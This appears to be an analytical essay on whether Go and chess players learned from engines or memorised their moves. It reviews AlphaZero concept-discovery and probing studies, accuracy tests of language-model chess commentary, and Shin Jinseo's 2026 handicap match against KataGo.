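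Go players memorise joseki one corner at a time. Early in the game, the corners hardly affect one another and the centre is empty. Vazquez Nuñez describes a practice game that, according to a database of 80,000 games, became new on move 7. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for each corner. Shin and colleagues would give this game a novelty index of 53 and treat the 29 moves after move 7 as evidence of how the players think for themselves.

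Players who knew only 20 corner sequences would still produce new positions in almost every game. The later study of opening patterns found that professional choice had narrowed to the equivalent of about 20 equally common corner sequences. Using any of the 20 in each of the four corners gives 160,000 combinations, more than the roughly 100,000 games in the database behind the novelty index. Players can also start and interrupt the sequences in different orders, which creates still more positions.

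This also explains how novelty could rise while openings became more alike. A handful of new corner sequences replaced the old ones, and each combination of them was new to the database. The fifth test doesn't get around the problem, because its 600,000 simulated moves amount to about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, far too few to contain most combinations of the sequences the engine plays most often.

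Vazquez Nuñez adds that an opening position usually has more than ten moves that are almost equally good, and that strong players roughly know which ones the engine rates highly. The position is therefore still familiar when an opponent plays the move the engine ranks third, and the reply may come from memory too. In a typical tournament game, Vazquez Nuñez has to make only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

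The objection removes most of the evidence that players were thinking for themselves in the graded positions, but it doesn't show that they weren't. Those five to ten decisions include which joseki to choose and when to leave it, and Morse thinks this is where engines taught professionals a principle. A player who chose better at these points would also raise the average. Nobody has graded these decisions separately from the memorised moves around them.

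Choi and colleagues found that openings improved most when both players were young and less when both were older. They rightly take this as a sign that players learned from engines, but it also slightly favours memory, because a memorised sequence lasts longer when the opponent knows it too. Younger players' move choices also suggest memory. Compared with older players, they gained 3.1 percentage points in how often they played the engine's first choice, but only 1.8 in how often they played one of its top five. Had they mainly become better at avoiding poor moves, they might have gained at least as much on the second measure, though most of their moves may already have been in the top five, leaving less room to improve.

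### Where in the game did the gains stop?

Vazquez Nuñez considers the first 60 moves the least important part of the game. They seldom decide it, and a game played to the end lasts around 240 moves. On this reading of the data, professionals copied the engine's opening patterns without understanding them well enough to play better afterwards.

In their 2021 study of Korean professionals, Shin, Kim and Kim found improvement over each player's first 50 moves, which takes the game to about move 100. By then most joseki are long over and the players are usually fighting in positions that neither has seen before. The claim that the gains stop at move 60 comes from misreading this study, which numbers each player's moves separately. The mistake is easy to make because the 2023 paper also cites the study as its reason for stopping at move 60 of the game.

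Choi and colleagues also found effects beyond move 60. They calculated younger players' average extra gain over longer and longer stretches of the game, and these averages imply a rough figure for each additional block of 30 moves. For example, the average is 0.183 over the first 60 moves and 0.209 over the first 30, so it must be about 0.157 over moves 31 to 60.

| Moves included | Younger players' extra gain per move, in percentage points | Implied gain in the last 30 of these moves |
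|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.209 | 0.21 |
| 1–60 | 0.183 | 0.16 |
| 1–90 | 0.169 | 0.14 |
| 1–120 | 0.156 | 0.12 |

The researchers also report averages over longer stretches of play, 0.131 for the first 150 moves and 0.053 for the first 180. The second is too small to distinguish from zero. Many games end before these points, so the longer averages come from a different set of games and can't be subtracted in the same way.

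Younger players' advantage shrinks by less than half by move 120. If it came only from knowing more opening sequences, it should almost disappear by move 90. The remaining advantage is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar positions. Another possible explanation is that the older players they were compared with lost some of their ability to read long sequences between 2015 and 2019, which would matter most in the middle of the game.

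Even on the longer count, players improved most at the start of the game. Choi and colleagues give two explanations. The opening offers more reasonable moves than anyone can work out, so players had relied on rules of thumb that an engine could correct. Openings also repeat. A professional who plays 100 practice games with an engine sees similar first moves 100 times but a particular mid-game position only once.

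So engines may offer more that a human can learn about openings than about later positions. This answers part of Vazquez Nuñez's criticism, because small gains in the middle of the game don't show that players studied badly. But it doesn't show that they understood the openings, because repetition makes openings easy to memorise. Repetition also trains intuition, and a player with better intuition would score well in similar positions that nobody had prepared.

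### Small errors that look large

Measuring mistakes by lost win rate distorts the comparison between early and late moves. On Vazquez Nuñez's computer, White's win rate on an empty board is 44 per cent with a komi of 6.5 and 60 per cent with a komi of 7.5. Losing a single point at the start of an even game therefore lowers the win rate by 16 percentage points, while a player whose win rate has fallen to 10 per cent can lose at most 10 percentage points, however bad the mistake.

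By this conversion, the improvement that Shin and colleagues found, 18 percentage points saved per player over the first 60 moves, equals little more than one point on the board. The flatter curve from KataGo's sample position, used earlier to illustrate win rates, would make it about three points. Both figures are a small part of a two-stone handicap.

Vazquez Nuñez considers the distortion minor as long as researchers compare moves from the same stage of the game. But it also weakens the claim that professionals did not improve later in the game. If late mistakes barely change the win rate, it can't reliably show whether players have learned to avoid them.

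Better openings could even make later play look worse. Suppose that a typical game used to reach move 100 with one player 10 points ahead. On the same illustrative curve, a 2-point mistake by the leader lowers their win rate by about 5 percentage points, from 91 to 86 per cent. If both players now handle the opening well, the game is still even at move 100, and the same mistake lowers the win rate by 11 percentage points. A player who makes as many mistakes as before would then get a lower grade for the middle of the game, and one whose grade stayed flat could have improved. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but researchers could avoid most of it by grading moves with KataGo's score estimate instead of win rate.

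### What would separate memory from understanding

A better test would also define novelty by the corner instead of the whole board. Researchers would look for the first move in a corner that appears neither in earlier professional games nor among the lines an engine usually shows there. They would then grade the next few local moves in points and compare players from before and after 2017 in positions of similar difficulty. Players who had only memorised more sequences would do better only up to the new move, while those who had absorbed the ideas would also do better after it, even if, like Kim Chae-young, they described what they had learned as a gut feeling.

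The test would also need newer games. The 2023 study's data end in 2021, and the other two teams' figures end in 2019 and March 2020. The Korean Baduk League's match rates from 2022 are slightly more recent, but they compare players within a single year, so they can't show whether anyone improved. A professional who turns 18 in 2026 was about nine when Leela Zero came out and has probably never studied seriously without an engine. These players have no style from before engines to compare with, so researchers would have to compare their games with those older professionals played at the same age.

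## Can the reasons behind engine moves be extracted and taught?

The studies of professional games could not control what the players had studied. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran an experiment instead. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that seem to be missing from human chess, showed examples to four grandmasters, and tested the grandmasters on new positions. They revised the paper for the journal *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

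### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero's network processes a position in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers called activations. The 19th layer, the last one before the network splits into its policy and value parts, produces 16,384 activations for every position. Schut and colleagues assume that an idea such as "White has more space" corresponds to a direction in these activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results should give a high number when the idea is present and a low one when it isn't.

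To find a direction, the researchers compare a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it examined and rejected. In their formula, z⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ for those after t moves of the rejected line, and v for the weights:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

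The condition on the right requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one after every move, up to a depth T of 5 or 10. The left side is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small sets most of the weights to zero. If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as printed, so the actual calculation presumably requires a small gap between the two lines' scores.

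Suppose a layer had only three activations. After one move, they are (2, 5, 1) in the line AlphaZero chose and (3, 1, 1) in the line it rejected. After two moves, they are (1, 6, 4) and (4, 2, 0). The weights (0, 1, 0) select the second activation, which is higher in the chosen line both times, so that activation is a candidate for the idea behind the choice.

The researchers also use rejected lines that branch off later, and only those that AlphaZero evaluated as clearly worse. They choose positions from AlphaZero's own games where a version rated 75 points lower chose a different move. This makes it likely that the network learned the concept late in training.

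But a direction found this way means little by itself. The calculation can adjust 16,384 weights to satisfy perhaps a few dozen comparisons, so it will nearly always find some direction that separates the two lines, even if that direction applies to no other position.

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that humans had already labelled. On positions held back for testing, the directions were correct in 92 per cent of comparisons for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and in 76 per cent for features from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations towards a theme's direction, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that such directions influence AlphaZero's moves, at least for the human themes tested.

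### Teachable and new

The first filter keeps a concept only if another network can learn it from examples. The researchers collect further positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one, and call them prototypes. The fully trained AlphaZero acts as the teacher, and an earlier version of it as the student. They measure how often the two prefer the same move in a set X of prototypes:

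$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{student's top move in } x = \text{teacher's top move in } x\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the moves are the same and 0 if they differ. The student is the latest version with an overlap below 20 per cent, so it plays reasonable chess but doesn't yet know the concept. It then trains on some of the prototypes by minimising

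$$\sum_{x} \sum_{m} \pi_t(m \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_t(m \mid x)}{\pi_s(m \mid x)}$$

where π_t and π_s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to move m in position x. The sum falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Finally, the researchers measure the overlap again on prototypes the student has not seen.

A student might improve only because it learns from a much stronger teacher, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

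The second filter is supposed to keep only concepts that are new to humans. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In the 19th layer, AlphaZero's games produced activations that vary in 8,269 independent directions, and the human games only 7,857. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from k directions found in the human games (uʰ) and from k directions found in AlphaZero's (uᵃ):

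$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

Each term is the part of the concept that the best possible reconstruction leaves out. The researchers kept a concept if the human games left more of it unexplained than AlphaZero's games did for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of 1,000 initial candidates would survive both filters.

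"New" may be too strong a word for these concepts. Under the formula, a concept passes if human games leave 30 per cent of it unexplained and AlphaZero's games leave 25 per cent, even though the human games account for most of it. Human games also record only what grandmasters played, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely dare to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective.

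### The grandmasters' scores

The *PNAS* paper identifies the players only by number, but the 2023 version names Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave as participants. Neither version shows which score belongs to which player.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and its main lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

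| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Each player saw about 24 to 32 different puzzles. The papers' figure of 36 to 48 counts the first set twice.

The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this figure a standard error of 0.12, which seems inconsistent with their own counts. The grandmasters solved at least 2 fewer puzzles on the two concepts where they did worse, so they must have solved at least 13 more on the eight where they improved to produce the total gain of 11. Results that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard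 errors above zero, instead of seven, though it is still unlikely to be pure chance.

The study had no control group, so even a real gain may not have come from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster knows that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles and that a slow, strange one is often right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players look for unusual ideas anyway. That may reduce the effect, but a player whose score rose from 0 to 5 was presumably looking for unusual ideas the first time too.

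The researchers trained some of the student networks on random positions, which was a suitable control. They could have added a similar control for the grandmasters, without recruiting more of them, by testing each player before and after the lesson on a few concepts it left out. If scores rose as much on those as on the concepts taught, the players had learned what kind of puzzle to expect rather than the concepts themselves.

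### What did the grandmasters learn?

The player who improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on one concept had started with a puzzle in which White's natural move is to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, lets Black chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and only then retreats to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king weak enough, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

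The grandmaster had chosen the natural move, but after seeing AlphaZero's lines called the detour clever because the pawn on h6 also gives White a target for a pawn advance. This is a real reason for the move, and anyone can check it by moving the pawn back and comparing the evaluations. However, it came from the grandmaster rather than AlphaZero, and was expressed in terms chess players already used.

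The concept that connects this puzzle with the others is much harder to state. In a second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. After the lesson, the player found a bishop move that forces a rook into passive defence, and another that prevents an enemy pawn advance. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses. Most good plans in chess fit that description, so it would hardly help a player find a particular move. The researchers also measured how the concept's direction relates to human concepts. The strongest links were with space and recapturing pieces, which doesn't narrow it down much either.

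"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" describes a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. The method doesn't produce labels or descriptions of the concepts, and the grandmasters never received any. The paper argues that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. This is reasonable, but without a description it is difficult to tell a new concept from a collection of positions that merely share some pattern in AlphaZero's activations.

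The grandmasters may still have picked up the kind of gut feeling that Kim Chae-young described. The study tests for this, since nobody could have memorised the new puzzles. It had no control, but with one it would have been better evidence that players had absorbed ideas than anything in the studies of professional games.

But the scoring is rough. Before the lesson, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in a puzzle on the concept of keeping more space despite having fewer pieces. The answer counted as correct even though the player missed much of the slow plan behind the move. After the lesson, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on that concept, because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

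Other answers lost points although the player had probably understood the position. According to Schut and colleagues, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. In one position, AlphaZero forces an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this "Practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could keep playing without risk and hope for a mistake. AlphaZero's evaluation is based on an opponent as good as itself, so forcing the draw and playing on were equal by that measure.

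A Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, raises a different doubt about the study. Its author thinks that players often notice the relevant idea but reject the move because they miss something in the calculation. In the bishop puzzle, for example, every grandmaster knows about provoking a pawn to advance, but it is hard to see, several moves ahead, that giving up the queen works. If so, many of the puzzles measured how far grandmasters can calculate, and grandmasters cannot learn AlphaZero's advantage in them from examples.

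### Human concepts inside the engine

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues started with human concepts that a program can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how mobile the pieces are. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept from the activations in one layer of AlphaZero's network. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on others.

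The probes recovered many human concepts, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. The researchers also worked out how much a pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen contributed to AlphaZero's evaluations, and got values close to those beginners learn.

But for most concepts, the probes improved until roughly the tenth of 20 layers, then levelled off or got worse. McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns in the activations without starting from human concepts, but could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

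In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a steeper decline in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They used probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were right up to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18; guessing would give about 50 per cent.

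The researchers conclude that the network's representations become "alien" as they get closer to a move. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's later layers may instead be selecting a move. Once a network has used the fact that White controls the centre, it doesn't need to keep that fact in a form that a probe can read. The later layers might contain strategic ideas unknown to humans, but the decline in what probes can read doesn't show that they do.

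Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless. They report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But their detailed results show drops of between 1 and 12 percentage points, most below 10. A probe trained on ordinary positions may also generalise badly to unusual ones even if the network doesn't rely on memorised patterns.

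These results matter for the grandmaster study because Schut and colleagues took their concepts from the 19th layer and the policy part that follows it, where human concepts fit worst. That makes it a sensible place to look for new concepts, but people are also least likely to have words for what they find there.

A concept may also be peculiar to one network. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the probabilities each network assigned to moves in a famous opening, before any search. Two networks gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two gave it 6 and 8 per cent and strongly favoured the older main move. Human experts consider the two moves about equally good. Someone who had studied only one of these networks could easily have mistaken a preference that arose by chance in training for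 a discovery about chess.

A network may not use a concept properly even if researchers can read that concept from its activations. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) makes this point about Go. Earlier researchers had used a Go network's activations to predict which Go terms would appear in human commentary.

### Explanations written by language models

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly because generated descriptions can fail. Other researchers have tried to generate descriptions with language models. In 2025, for example, Jaechang Kim and colleagues extracted human concepts from a chess network and gave them to a language model, which used them to write commentary on a move.

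In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such commentary is true. They asked language models to explain 325 chess moves to a club player, split the explanations into small claims such as "the queen attacks the bishop", and checked these with chess programs. For 125 of the moves, they also had a list of the important ideas, taken from human experts' annotations. Some models could consult Stockfish and other chess tools before writing.

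| Model | False claims, without and with tools | Expert ideas covered, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% → 6.7% | 58.2% → 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.6% | 30.1% → 53.2% |

Gemini covered fewer ideas with tools than without them because it often used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had no tools, and more than half of its claims were false. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current rates of false claims are probably lower.

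The true rates for these models may be higher than the table shows. GPT-5.4, which checked the claims using chess tools, missed 21 per cent of those that four human players had all confidently marked as false. The check also leaves out purely strategic claims, because no tool can settle them. Those are the claims a player most needs when the engine recommends a quiet move with no forced line behind it.

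Without tools, the models hardly ever identified bad moves. On a scale where 100 means criticising every bad move and no sound one, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without tools and 97.6 with them, because it could then look up Stockfish's verdict. The model gets the verdict first and then writes reasons for it, much as a human commentator does with an engine on the screen. Those reasons may all be true and still have little to do with why the engine's search favoured the move.

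Readers can't rely on the quality of the writing to spot the errors. Hebbar and colleagues describe one commentary in which two of three claims were false. An earlier scoring method, in which a language model rates the commentary as a whole, gave it 4.9 out of 5.

Commentary that follows the engine's numbers also emphasizes the wrong things. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) found that its commentary system dwelt on small changes in evaluation that human commentators ignore, and missed sacrifices and quiet winning moves. Such a system can miss a brilliant move because the engine's evaluation already takes into account the best move the engine has found, so the number hardly changes when the player makes it.

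### Can the model that explains also choose the move?

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tried to connect the explanation more closely to the choice of move. Their model, QUEEN, is a small language model with direct access to the activations of a Leela Chess Zero network. They first taught it to answer questions about the board. QUEEN then wrote explanations for the positions after three promising moves, and another language model combined these into an explanation of the original position. They then trained QUEEN on the combined explanation.

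After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its recommended move was a serious mistake only 3 per cent of the time. But a third of the continuations it gave to support its moves contained at least one mistake, which the researchers define as a move that lowers the expected score by 10 percentage points or more.

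A model can play chess very well and still explain its moves badly, as QUEEN does. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, graded how accurately the explanations used chess concepts. It gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61, although its own chess rating was more than 600 points below QUEEN's. The grader may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN describes tactical patterns that don't exist and that its training can pass these errors on.

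Bhaskar and colleagues also worried that QUEEN might copy the Leela network's top move and generate a reason afterwards. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and its choice differed from Leela's top move in 53.8 per cent of them. This shows that QUEEN does more than copy, but not that its stated reasons determine its choice. In the published sample explanation, QUEEN's move appears almost at once and the reasons for it follow. The researchers could test whether the reasons affect the choice by changing them partway through an explanation and seeing whether the final recommendation changes.

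Explanations of Go moves seem less developed. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. In one position it suggested a move that a strong player would describe as cutting Black's stones apart to punish an overambitious attack. Its explanation was that the move neutralised Black's offensive and built a solid base. This is not exactly wrong, but it would fit hundreds of other moves. LoGos's developers did not reward it for using Go terms correctly, because they knew of no language model that could interpret the terms well enough to judge.

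Human teachers' comments could help explain engine moves. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses about 69,000 positions that strong players had reviewed for weaker ones, together with KataGo's win rates, score estimates and maps of likely territory. A program can check a written claim that Black is ahead against KataGo's figures, but it can't use them to confirm that a move was in the right direction, which is the kind of judgement that made move 37 so hard to assess.

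A player can test some machine-written explanations by changing the position, as in the bishop puzzle. If the player removes the feature an explanation relies on and the engine still recommends the move, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

Neither Hebbar and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether people play better after reading the explanations. The grandmaster study tested learning but gave players no written explanations. A natural next experiment would give some players AlphaZero's lines alone, give others the same lines with a checked explanation, and compare their results on new puzzles.

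## When did following the engine without understanding pay off, and when did it fail?

An engine's estimate for a move is based on both sides continuing to play like the engine. A person who copies or memorises the move gets that value only if they also find the necessary follow-up moves. The same recommendation can therefore be excellent for one player and a mistake for another.

### What a move is worth to the person playing it

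Suppose an engine gives its first choice a win rate of 60 per cent, but the player must find three exact replies later to keep it. If the player misses any of them, the win rate falls to 30 per cent. The player finds each reply with a probability of 0.8, and so finds all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The move's value to this player is:

$$0.512 \times 60 + 0.488 \times 30 \approx 45$$

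A simple move that the engine rates at 55, and that needs no exact replies, is about ten percentage points better for this player, although the engine ranks it lower. More generally, if E is the engine's value, L the value after a slip, p the chance of finding each reply and n the number of replies, then:

$$\text{value to the player} = L + (E - L)\,p^{\,n}$$

The player in the example would have to find each reply about 94 per cent of the time before the engine's first choice became the better one. Memorising some of the replies also helps:

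| Replies the player knows by heart | Value of the engine's first choice |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The first | 49% |
| The first two | 54% |
| All three | 60% |

A player who has learned two of the three replies would still do slightly better with the simple move. The results in the table also depend on the opponent playing the moves the player prepared for.

Opponents have to find exact moves too, so preparation can be worth more than the engine's rating. Suppose a player knows a whole line by heart and the engine gives it a 55 per cent win rate. The opponent has never seen the line and must find three exact replies, each with a probability of 0.8. If a single slip raises the prepared player's win rate to 80 per cent, that player's average win rate is about 67 per cent.

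Nobody knows these probabilities for a real position, but players can roughly judge how precisely a line must be played. At each of their own moves in the engine's continuation, they can check how much worse the second-best move is than the best. If the second-best move is nearly as good every time, they don't need to find the exact best move. If it would lose the game at each of four consecutive moves, a player who can't remember the line should probably choose a different one.

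### Engines that allow for weaker players

Weakening an engine doesn't make its advice easier to follow. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves of weakened versions of Stockfish with human players' moves. A version that looked one move deep matched human moves more often than one that looked five moves deep, and a version that looked 15 moves deep matched them most often. The weak versions lost about as many games as a club player would, but they played different moves and resembled weak players no more than strong players.

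The researchers therefore built Maia, an engine with a network like AlphaZero's, and trained each version to predict the next move of human players at a particular level. Maia predicts about half of these moves correctly, many more than Stockfish does, and each version is most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. A program like this could supply the missing probability in the formula because it estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to find the next move in a line.

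*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) presents engines that account for a weaker partner when choosing moves. The engines were tested in two kinds of team chess. In the first, a random draw before each move decides whether the strong engine or its weak partner plays. In the second, one partner names a type of piece and the other decides where to move it. The new engines did better at these games than an engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. Ordinary engines were poor partners because they chose moves without considering that someone else might have to play the next one.

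The study confirms that the best move depends on who has to continue, but the weak partners were also engines, so it doesn't show that people would win more games with such advice. Players who always got the simple move would also never practise finding the three replies, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to improve.

### A game won at home

Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, won a famous game through preparation in January 2013. Playing Black against Levon Aronian at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands, he let White capture a pawn beside his own king, then offered a bishop and then a knight to open lines towards White's king. Aronian resigned after 23 moves. Anand said he had prepared the idea for his 2012 title match against Boris Gelfand.

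The line suited memorisation because the threats were so direct that Aronian had few reasonable replies at each move, and the attack decided the game soon after the critical position. In the formula, Anand's p was close to 1, while Aronian had to solve everything at the board. But Anand could certainly have explained his moves, which ended in threats against the king. His win is therefore good evidence for preparation but little evidence about moves that a player can't explain.

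Preparation rarely decides a game this quickly. In Carlsen's win against Matlakov, for example, the memorised moves ran out early and Carlsen had to find the rest himself.

### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

Shin's match in Seoul in July 2026 was the first serious one between the top human Go player and an engine since Ke Jie's in 2017. Shin played Black with a two-stone handicap in all three games, and White got half a point of komi. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that he started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99 per cent win rate.

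That 99 per cent assumes that both sides play at KataGo's strength. Human professionals with the same handicap win only about 10 per cent of their fast online games against FineArt. They lose a little with each move, and over the next 200 moves they give up a lead that would be decisive between two engines.

The conditions favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. The organisers also did not turn on KataGo's handicap mode, which drops the usual assumption that the opponent is equally strong. KataGo learned this mode from games between copies of itself with different numbers of playouts. In this mode, it tends to choose moves that a copy with fewer playouts would answer badly.

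#### Game 1

KataGo opened the first game by approaching a corner stone from three spaces away, which hardly anyone plays. Morse, who followed the match closely, told Lantz that the move made him think the handicap mode was on. By Morse's account of an interview with Shin, Shin similarly concluded that KataGo would play moves designed to exploit him instead of the best ones, and he became too defensive. When that left him needing to gain more, he attacked too hard in the centre and started a fight he couldn't win. He resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

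Shin attributed an intention to KataGo's move and changed his own play accordingly. His inference was reasonable, but its premise was false. Handicap mode was off, so KataGo was not choosing moves for their effect on a weaker player. Its search includes a little randomness, but Morse considers it astoundingly unlikely that this produced the move, so the move remains unexplained.

羊城晚报 describes a more general form of the problem. When an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its weak groups undefended, a human opponent assumes that it has already worked out the answer, which affects both the player's nerves and strategy. This assumption is a kind of deference, and it is hard to give up because it is usually correct.

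#### Game 2

For the second game Shin chose the long flying knife joseki. It fills a large area with stones whose places are more or less settled, which leaves KataGo less room to make up its deficit. He had memorised the answers from KataGo, so for a long stretch he played the engine's own moves against it.

KataGo probably played the complicated line because its estimates for that line were as good as those for any other. Morse says that KataGo expected the complications to be too hard for a human, but that doesn't fit a search that assumed an equal opponent. Morse is right that KataGo had no information about Shin's having studied them. Either way, Shin did not need to understand every move for the plan to work, as long as he remembered the sequence and saw that a smaller board was good for the player who was ahead.

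After that, Shin had to work out his own moves. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He found the right move, kept his lead through the endgame, and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. Morse thinks KataGo might have won with its handicap mode on, because it would have made the fight harder for Shin to survive.

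Shin's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 4.5 in this game. He made roughly 145 moves, so he lost about a tenth of a point more per move than KataGo did. The memorised sequence was valuable partly because it let him play several dozen moves while losing almost no points.

#### Game 3

KataGo opened the third game differently, and Shin avoided any large fight. According to 观察者网, he attacked at move 80, built a large area of influence from the top side into the centre, and turned it into territory. He then kept counting the score until the end and won by 11.5 points.

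Morse says Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of value to simplify the position. As in the invented example, a player 15 points ahead can accept a move that KataGo rates half a point lower if it removes a fight in which one mistake loses ten points. So Shin won partly by declining moves the engine would have recommended. AlphaGo's slack endgame moves followed the same logic, but AlphaGo could estimate its own chance of winning, while Shin had to judge how well he would handle what came next.

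He finished only 7 points below where he started, which is less than an ordinary komi. Morse mentions but doesn't believe the idea that he could therefore have kept an even game close. Morse is surely right, because a player who starts an even game has no lead to give up for simplicity.

#### How much the match shows

With the 10 per cent chance per game that professionals have against FineArt, Shin would have won at least two games out of three only about 3 per cent of the time. His real chances were probably much better, because he is stronger than the average professional and had hours to think, but three games are too few to show how much better. According to 观察者网, people in the Go world had thought before the match that one win would be a success.

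Next year the organisers may switch on the handicap mode and let KataGo think during Shin's turns. This would usefully test his method, because a memorised sequence would still take up space on the board but the fights after it would be more dangerous.

### Where the memorised line ends

Other players have lost games by playing the flying knife. Morse says that humans still trick one another in it after years of study and make many mistakes in it in competitive games. A player who misremembers one move in such a sequence often loses a whole corner, so L in the formula is very low. Shin could choose it because he remembered it reliably and, since he was ahead, mainly wanted the board to fill up.

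A well-known failure in chess dates from 2004, when engines were much weaker. In the eighth game of his title match against Peter Leko, Vladimir Kramnik followed his preparation and gave up his queen for a rook, relying on a pawn that was about to become a new queen. His team had checked the line with a computer, but not for long enough. Leko found a quiet queen move that the preparation had missed, and Kramnik resigned seven moves later. He had presumably trusted the computer's favourable evaluation more than he would have trusted his own judgement of a position without his queen.

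Leko had time to look for the flaw because he was thinking for himself, while Kramnik was still playing from memory. Preparation seems to carry this danger in general, because a player who has blitzed out 20 memorized moves has spent no time studying the position, while the opponent may have spent an hour on it. This fits Anicker's observation that chess players often go wrong soon after they leave their preparation, though nobody has counted how often that happens or compared those mistakes with the ones players make in positions they reached unaided.

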